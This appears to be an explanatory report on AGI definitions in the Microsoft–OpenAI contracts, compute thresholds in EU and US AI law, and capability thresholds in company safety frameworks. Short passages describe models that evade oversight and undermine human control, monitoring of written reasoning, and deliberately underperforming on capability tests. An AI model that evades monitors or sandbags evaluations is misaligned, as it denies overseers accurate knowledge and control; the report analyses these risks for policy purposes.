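In December 2024 The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with the "ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this profit condition as an addition to a test like the charter's, so a system would have had to meet both.

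The figure came from what OpenAI had promised its investors. In 2019 OpenAI had capped their returns, but the cap was so high that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted it was much of a constraint. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on an investment of about $13 billion. The profit test was therefore probably meant to stop OpenAI from cutting off its investors before its technology could earn enough to pay them in full. It also made the charter's vague standard look more concrete.

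The threshold might also have risen automatically. GeekWire describes a footnote in a Microsoft memo that showed the return increasing by 20% a year from 2025, which would roughly double it in four years (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). If the increase applied to the investors' maximum, the profits required for AGI would have roughly doubled too. A system that would have qualified as AGI in 2024 might then have failed to qualify in 2028, even with the same capabilities.

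The words "ability to generate" meant that OpenAI did not need to have earned the money already, which mattered because it did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The evidence would have been a forecast, and each company would have had reason to prefer a different one.

Profits can also be high when a system's abilities are limited, or low when they are broad. Suppose one company sells a decent writing assistant to 500 million people at $10 a month. It makes $20 billion in profit on $60 billion in revenue each year, so its total profit reaches $100 billion in five years, though the assistant can only tidy up prose. A second company builds a system that can do any office job, but three rivals release equally good ones the same month. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of running the systems, and the second company earns almost nothing. A test based on profit alone would count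 the writing assistant as AGI but not the system that can do any office job.

Requiring a system to meet both the profit test and the charter's standard would exclude the writing assistant. It would still miss the second company, because adding a condition can prevent false alarms but not misses. This suited Microsoft, which had much more to fear from a false alarm than from a miss.

Counting jobs instead of profits would have the same problem. Aguilera Briones notes that a system can displace workers because it is cheap, without matching their thinking, and can match human thinking in areas where nobody pays for the work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has suggested that the real benchmark is the world economy growing at 10% a year. That benchmark would miss a very capable system while businesses were slow to adopt it.

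### The expert panel

By 2025 AGI no longer seemed like a fantasy, and OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm to prepare for a possible stock market listing, which required Microsoft's approval. The Decoder relayed a report that Microsoft was withholding approval to get the AGI clause removed. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely.

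OpenAI and Microsoft compromised in October 2025. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft took a stake of about 27% in the restructured company, and its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032, even if OpenAI achieved AGI before then. Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

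Reuters puts that share at about 20%. So for every $100 of revenue, a verdict that OpenAI had reached AGI would have let it keep $20 it would otherwise have owed Microsoft. With its 27% stake in OpenAI, Microsoft would have benefited indirectly from about $5.40 of that, leaving it $14.60 worse off. Microsoft still had good reason to prefer a late verdict, but it no longer risked losing access to the models.

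The agreement also contained an input proxy. Microsoft could now pursue AGI independently, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before a declaration, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. These limits were well above what leading models needed at the time. Before training a model, Microsoft could work out whether it would exceed the limits, but nobody could be sure how the panel would rule on AGI. An early declaration would have freed Microsoft from the limits, which is the main way it might have gained from AGI arriving sooner.

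The panel was a safeguard against OpenAI declaring AGI before reaching it. Under the announced terms, the panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration, so it could not have stepped in if OpenAI had reached AGI without declaring it. OpenAI might have had reasons to stay silent, such as avoiding attention from regulators.

The companies also did not disclose how the panel would work. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* noted that its criteria were unclear, and *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* asked who would choose the experts. The panel's verdict would have depended heavily on the criteria and on who chose the experts.

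Other industries have found clearer triggers. Reuters gives the example of catastrophe bonds, whose buyers agree to cover losses from disasters such as hurricanes. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in court over what their agreement covered. Such bonds now tend to use easily observed triggers, like the wind speed at a given location. Similarly, when one drug company buys another, a later payment may depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a treatment by a certain date.

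Like the drug regulator, the panel was an outside judge, but it had no published standards or past decisions to guide it. A wind gauge avoids that problem but loses some accuracy, since a storm can wreck a city without setting a record at the gauge. The $100 billion figure had a similar weakness, because OpenAI could build AGI without reaching it.

### Removing the trigger

In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, one of Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft issued a joint statement the same day to make clear that the deals had not altered Microsoft's rights. They confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged.

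Amazon may also have had an AGI clause. Reuters cites a report that part of Amazon's investment could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI, which would have given OpenAI another reason to declare AGI early. But Amazon had completed its full $50 billion investment by the end of July, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

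The Microsoft clause lasted only two months after the joint statement. Under the terms OpenAI published on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. GeekWire cites a report that the cap is $38 billion. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the AGI condition was gone.

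Aguilera Briones notes that the public documents don't explain why the companies made the change, or whether the panel still has any role. One plausible reason is that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares. Investors would have struggled to value a company that might stop owing a fifth of its revenue whenever a panel decided it had achieved AGI. Altman had also told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing" and that OpenAI was therefore not making new deals that would end when it arrived.

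### When the claimant chooses the test

Aguilera Briones designed a framework for judging whether a definition of AGI could settle a public claim that someone has built it. It rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

1. Is there a test whose result competent judges would agree on?
2. Does the definition require ability across many domains, without letting anyone change the domains after seeing the results?
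3. Does it state whether the system must act autonomously?
4. Does it specify whom or what the system must match?
5. Does it keep the same meaning over time?

The framework deliberately has no total score. A separate audit records who controls the definition, who profits from it, who certifies the verdict, and whether outsiders can check or appeal that verdict.

The charter's definition rates "partial" on all five criteria. For example, it compares AI with human workers but doesn't specify how good those workers are, or what quality and cost the AI must achieve. It requires success at most economically valuable work but doesn't list that work, so whoever applies the definition has to.

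Suppose there are 100 equally valuable kinds of work, and a model outperforms people at 40 of them. Its developer tests it on 60 kinds, including those 40, and reports that it beats people at two-thirds of them. An outsider who had decided beforehand to test all 100 would report 40%, which is not "most". As Aguilera Briones stresses, a claimant's choice of test doesn't make the result false, but it weakens the inference from that result to general ability.

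A definition that requires only superhuman performance on tasks the claimant selects does worse than the charter's definition, scoring "low" on every criterion except the first. The 2025 panel would have solved part of the problem by having outsiders check OpenAI's claim. It would have been a better safeguard if the companies had also published the definition and let outsiders choose the tasks in advance.

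These criteria suit a clause that governs payments between two companies. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that if the aim were to give early warning of danger, more false alarms would be acceptable and the criteria would need different weights. Microsoft and OpenAI could also renegotiate a bad definition, but a government that adopts a company's definition may have no say when the company revises it.

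### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Altman's public remarks about AGI have varied. In August 2025, two months before the panel agreement, he called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder. Later that year, Reuters reported, he said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed. Shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

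Days later, at a press briefing for the launch, Greg Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), when someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

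Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, with OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at stake. By September, Brockman's claim had no contractual effect, and Siegler thought OpenAI was just using the term for marketing. Brockman may well have been sincere, but by then the claim carried little risk for OpenAI and could bring it publicity.

Brockman also left the definition of AGI open, so no test result could refute his claim that it had arrived. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified, adding, "I think we're there." He pointed to Astra's skill at operating a computer and its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but neither shows that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

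Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) collected other reactions. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a major OpenAI partner, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, replied that no definition or measurement was stable enough to support the claim. She objected that the charter puts economic productivity above things like care and ethical judgement. She also criticised another of OpenAI's definitions, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", because it does not specify which humans, or smarter at what.

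Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Such failures would refute a claim that Astra matches every human cognitive ability, but they would not show that it falls short of the charter's definition, because an eight-year-old's abilities have little economic value.

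## Training-compute thresholds in law

Microsoft and OpenAI could agree to wait for a panel's verdict on AGI, but a legislature that wants developers to assess a model's dangers before release needs a threshold developers can check in advance. Several laws therefore base their thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as a multiplication.

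### Why legislators chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gives four reasons for using training compute as a threshold. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Developers can estimate compute before training starts. Outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, may be able to check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Compute is expensive, so a threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year.

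The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) called benchmarks "too immature" to classify models reliably. It considered compute an imperfect proxy but the best metric for legal certainty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) objects that tests for dangerous abilities miss failures that nobody has thought to test for. Measuring training compute doesn't reveal those failures either, but regulators can use it to choose which models to examine.

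Counting the operations used to train a model doesn't require a theory of intelligence. However, legislators care about what the model can do, so the count is useful to them only if it tracks the model's capabilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between the property that deserves scrutiny and what people can measure.

### Estimating a model's training compute

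The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for large language models of the usual type:

C ≈ 6 × P × D.

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it is trained on. The factor of 6 comes from the operations needed per parameter for each token: about two to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

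In July 2024, Meta released two versions of Llama 3.1 that fall on opposite sides of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. It trained both on roughly 15 trillion tokens.

| Model | Calculation | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

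The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, wrongly placing the model above the threshold.

A developer can also work from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time in seconds, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed it actually achieves. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 100 days. If each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that, the total is

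10,000 × 8,640,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two kinds of estimate to check what developers report. The Commission's guidelines allow an error of 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ might have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and still have followed the rules for estimating.

### The EU's presumption

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition is based on behaviour rather than compute, and its standard rises as the best models improve. However, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls training compute only "one of the relevant approximations"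 for what a model can do.

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing needs ahead, so under the guidelines they should estimate their training compute before the main training run begins, and notify the Commission then if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

The developer can use actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that its model is an exception. It must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot base the argument on safety measures, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage a capable model's risk rather than as a reason to classify the model differently.

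The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. *Annex XIII* lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other tests of ability
- reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered businesses there have access
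- the number of registered end users.

The EU judges which models matter by their behaviour and uses training compute, an input, to decide which developers to examine first. A developer can rebut the classification if its model exceeds the compute threshold but is not capable enough to matter, and the Commission can designate a capable model that falls below the threshold. The second correction is harder because the Commission first has to find out that a smaller model is unusually capable, whereas a developer already knows its own model and has a reason to contest the classification.

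The developer of a classified model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft or attack. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, including the power to impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

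The EU uses the same approach, with a lower threshold, to decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model qualifies if it can competently do a wide range of tasks, and the guidelines treat training compute above 10²³ FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as an indication that it can. But a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech would not qualify.

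The Commission's own examples show how rough this indication is. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, just below the lower threshold. Another with only 600 million parameters used 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, above the threshold, because it was trained on about eleven times as much text. The larger model may well be more capable.

### Thresholds in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first American threshold in October 2023, requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the order also covered computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had fast enough internal networks. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in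 office in January 2025, but state law still uses the 10²⁶ figure.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. All developers of these models must publish certain information about them and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

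New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that replaced the spending test with one based on revenue and brought the bill closer to California's law.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Test of company size | Main consequences | Status |
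| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Risk assessment, evaluations, incident reports, security | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | None | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million in revenue for the fullest duties | Published safety framework, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
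| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US House draft, June 2026 | 10²⁶ | $50 million and $500 million in revenue | Transparency, outside audits, whistleblower protection | Discussion draft |

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft by a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives, would keep the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a national law. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. A model built with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore cross the threshold if its developer later added 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning.

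The count also covers any other "substantial modification", but the draft defines this partly as a change in how the developer deploys the model, such as releasing its parameters to the public. A change like this can greatly alter the danger while adding almost no compute.

The draft applies only to companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year. A second threshold of $500 million separates out large developers. Revenue shows whether a company can afford lawyers and auditors rather than what its models can do. At an assumed $2 an hour for each chip in the earlier example, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. A start-up with rich investors could afford that before it had sold anything. It would not count as a frontier developer under the House draft, but it would still have the basic duties in California.

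### How well compute tracks ability

More compute generally produces a better model if developers use the same methods, but the methods keep improving. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ in a little over two years.

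A good example is Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024. It has 70 billion parameters and, by the formula, used slightly more than 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It scored 77% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 74% for the much larger Llama 3.1, and 86% on a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 89%. Meta reached similar ability with about a sixth of the compute, and the newer model was below the EU's threshold.

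DeepSeek-V3 is a clearer example of a model the threshold missed. It did about as well on many benchmarks as the best American models at the time of its release, which arguably gave it high-impact capabilities under the Act's definition. But its training compute was only a third of the amount that triggers the presumption.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher", makes such cases easier to produce. The EU's guidelines count the computation used to generate private training data, including data the developer discards, but not the computation used to train the teacher.

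Suppose a teacher model with 400 billion parameters, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, generates a trillion tokens. This takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10²³ FLOP in total. A student model with 20 billion parameters then trains on those tokens and nine trillion others, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The student's official total is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, although it has benefited from a training run that used four times the threshold.

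Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would cause the opposite problem. Every student of a large teacher would be over the threshold, even one small enough to run on a phone and much less capable than its teacher. New York's original bill had an intermediate rule, which covered a distilled model only if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million.

Training-compute thresholds also miss compute used after training. OpenAI's o3 raised its ARC-AGI-1 score from 75.7% to 87.5% by using 172 times as much compute to answer, with no change in its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing thresholds and found that none attaches a duty to inference, the computation a model performs when people use it. The EU counts the compute a model uses to generate training text, but not the compute it uses to answer customers. Training compute becomes a less useful measure of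 a model's ability as that ability depends more on inference.

Erben and colleagues accept that the link between compute and capability has been weakened by developments such as reasoning models like OpenAI's o1, training data written by other models, and frequent updates that blur the difference between a new model and a revised one. They still call compute the best available proxy for a model's potential before its release, because the alternatives do worse on the practical requirements.

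### Reporting and avoidance

Regulators depend on developers to report how much compute they use for training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that no government has an independent technical way to verify reported compute or to confirm that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. It adds that developers might avoid a threshold through distillation or fine-tuning, or by splitting a training run across places that report separately. Erben and colleagues discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters as possible remedies.

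One advantage of a compute threshold over a test of ability is that it is harder to evade without making the model less capable. If a high score triggers legal duties, a developer could train its model to do badly on the test and lose nothing else. To stay below a compute threshold without lying, the developer has to train a smaller model, use less data or find more efficient methods. The first two usually reduce the model's ability, but more efficient methods do not, and developers want to find them anyway.

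### How many models cross the threshold

When EU negotiators agreed on the threshold in late 2023, very few models exceeded it. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training runs, had identified more than 30. Tech Jack Solutions reported 12 "notable" models in Epoch AI's data for April 2026, but its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reported more than 30 a month later. The two figures probably cover different sets of models, since developers are unlikely to have released 20 such models in a month. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the months after April.

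Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. The counts rise because training runs are growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that training compute for leading systems doubles about every six months, a tenfold increase in 20 months. At that rate, a threshold that only the world's largest model now reaches will be a tenth of the largest run in less than two years.

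### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler made the best-known case for these rules in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Limitations in AI Regulation* (2024). They argued that compute should work as an initial filter. In their view, crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer study, and the results of that study, rather than compute alone, should determine what safeguards a model needs.

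In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. She pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and said that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She recommended thresholds that adjust as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

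Much of the later evidence supports Hooker on the facts. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 fit her paper's argument, and *Beyond Training* describes a gap that has grown with reasoning models. But these cases weaken Heim and Koessler's proposal less than they weaken a rule based on compute alone, because a filter can miss some models and still work if regulators have another way to catch them. The EU can designate models that the filter misses. The California and New York laws have no equivalent, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is outside their definition of a frontier model whatever it can do.

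The two sides have also moved closer together. Heim co-wrote Erben's 2025 study, which recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a particular level of ability. That requires updating the threshold regularly, as Hooker wanted. *Beyond Training* likewise describes compute thresholds as useful for identifying potentially capable models during training, but not for governing them afterwards.

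As with the hacking test, the right threshold depends on the legal consequence of crossing it. A low threshold suits a duty to notify, which is easy to comply with, but a ban on every model above a compute threshold would be very hard to justify on compute alone. Companies' own safety policies mostly rely on tests for dangerous abilities instead, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill to ban superintelligence defines it by what a system can do.

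### Raising or lowering the threshold

Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The EU's definition is tied to the most advanced models at the time, and the guidelines state that it does not refer to a fixed level of capability. As training runs grow, the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold covers more models that are far from the most advanced, so the EU should raise it.

The House draft defines a catastrophic risk by a fixed level of harm, either death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. California uses similar figures. If the compute needed to reach a dangerous ability keeps halving every eight months, a threshold meant to catch that ability should fall. But the lower it falls, the more harmless models it will include, and testing for the ability directly becomes a better option.

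A threshold could also move automatically. Kumar and Manning considered one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and forecast that it would capture about 14 to 16 models a year until 2028. These match the group of models that Erben and colleagues want regulators to study. But a developer planning a run could not be sure where the threshold would be when the run finished, because a rival might complete a larger one first. A moving threshold would therefore lose some of the legal certainty that made compute attractive.

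The EU can change its threshold without passing a new law, because *Article 51* directs the Commission to update it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had not committed to an update.

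The Commission has also "de-prioritized" the criteria for designating models below the threshold, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). These criteria matter more as training becomes more efficient and models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP become more capable.

The consolidated text of the EU's AI Act, dated 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Parliament and the EU's member governments amended other parts of the Act in May 2026, mainly to deal with delays in carrying it out, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, with later updates). On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers who ignore the threshold.

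## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set thresholds based on a few abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, rather than on training compute or AGI. Each framework sets out the precautions the company will take once a model has one of these abilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these voluntary frameworks have become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

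### From a threat to a decision

Each threshold starts from a threat model, an account of how an AI system could lead to severe harm. In one of Anthropic's threat models, someone with little training uses an AI model to make a weapon that would otherwise require an expert. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore sets the threshold at a model that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic tests for this ability, and a model that has it needs stronger safeguards against misuse and theft.

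A higher threshold covers new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The policy suggests comparing the model's effect with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Because this baseline is fixed, the threshold does not rise as models improve, unlike the threshold in the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities.

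OpenAI defines two levels for each kind of danger: High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open new ones. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a Critical model as one that can find unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack "many well-protected systems", without a human directing each stage.

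Google calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". One level in its 2025 framework covers models that might work against their operators. A model reaches this level if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further precautions, Google could not rule out the model seriously undermining human control. As a precaution, Google proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning.

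All three thresholds are behavioural, and none requires general intelligence. A model could cross OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold even if it could not do unrelated tasks, such as planning an event.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which its policy reserved for models over the weapons threshold, although it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed that threshold. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, a model could keep the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Anthropic had shown this for its earlier models but decided it could not do so for Opus 4.

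Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 describes a test in which volunteers drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans written with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as plans written with only the internet. This is a large difference, but producing a working weapon takes more than a good plan, and nobody could ethically test the remaining steps. Anthropic's rule required proof that the model lacked the ability, whereas a rule requiring proof that the model had it would have let the company keep its weaker safeguards.

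The ASL-3 safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and uses extra security to prevent theft of the model. The policy required a further assessment to confirm that Opus 4 did not need even stronger protection. If the model was in fact harmless, Anthropic spent money and engineering time on safeguards it didn't need, and the classifiers occasionally blocked a biology student's innocent question.

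### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was also unable at first to rule an ability out. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal tests. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it stated that the model met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

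Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark and 42.4% on ExploitGym, far ahead of GPT-5.6. Neither score alone establishes whether Astra met the threshold, because the first test is saturated and 42.4% on the second has no obvious translation into "many well-protected systems". Somebody had to judge whether the evidence as a whole fitted the threshold's wording, which is probably why OpenAI consulted experts.

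The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it must also reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans a release. That makes sense for hacking, because a thief could steal the model before its launch, or the model could attack other systems during testing. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. As *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time, the framework did not yet specify the response to a Critical model.

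OpenAI therefore had to work out much of its response once it had such a model. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved copies and monitoring of its tool use. OpenAI also restricted what customers could do at launch. Astra would review code for security flaws but would not write programs to exploit them. OpenAI planned to give a group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first, and then extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

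The highest level on OpenAI's scale led to a restricted release rather than a halt. The company had written the threshold, run the tests and judged whether its own safeguards were good enough. Aguilera Briones would want an audit to record this concentration of roles.

According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to do the latter alone. It argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon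 have one.

That argument may be right about the race. It also means that crossing a threshold now commits Anthropic to less than it once did, even for the same ability.

### Doubling the pace of AI research

The threshold for automated AI research is different because it can depend on how fast a whole company is progressing. Anthropic tests for this danger partly because rapid AI progress could bring on all the other dangers. Under its current policy, the threshold is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed or the company expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

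The replacement test is behavioural. The doubling test is defined by an outcome, with a condition on what causes it, since the same acceleration would not count if it came entirely from hiring more people or buying more chips.

"Doubling" needs care here. Anthropic's example supposes that in a normal year, computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that the two together give a ninefold gain:

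3 × 3 = 9.

At double the rate, one year brings two years' progress, which is a gain of

9 × 9 = 81.

If computing power still grows only threefold in that year, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three years' worth of progress (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). Doubling researchers' productivity would be far from enough.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares the speed-up in research labour with what would be needed to double overall progress. She supposes that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so in a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that amount, or about 4 to 9 times. Allowing for good ideas getting harder to find, she guesses that the speed-up in labour is now about 10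 times. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put it at about 12 times, though people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

The threshold has changed several times. In 2025 one version was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the lower of its two research thresholds, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the company's evidence did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was low. The evidence included a staff survey, which METR thought was not very informative because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

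The threshold for the Critical level in OpenAI's 2025 framework was much higher than Anthropic's. One way to reach it was for AI to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. A company could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold while remaining far below OpenAI's.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

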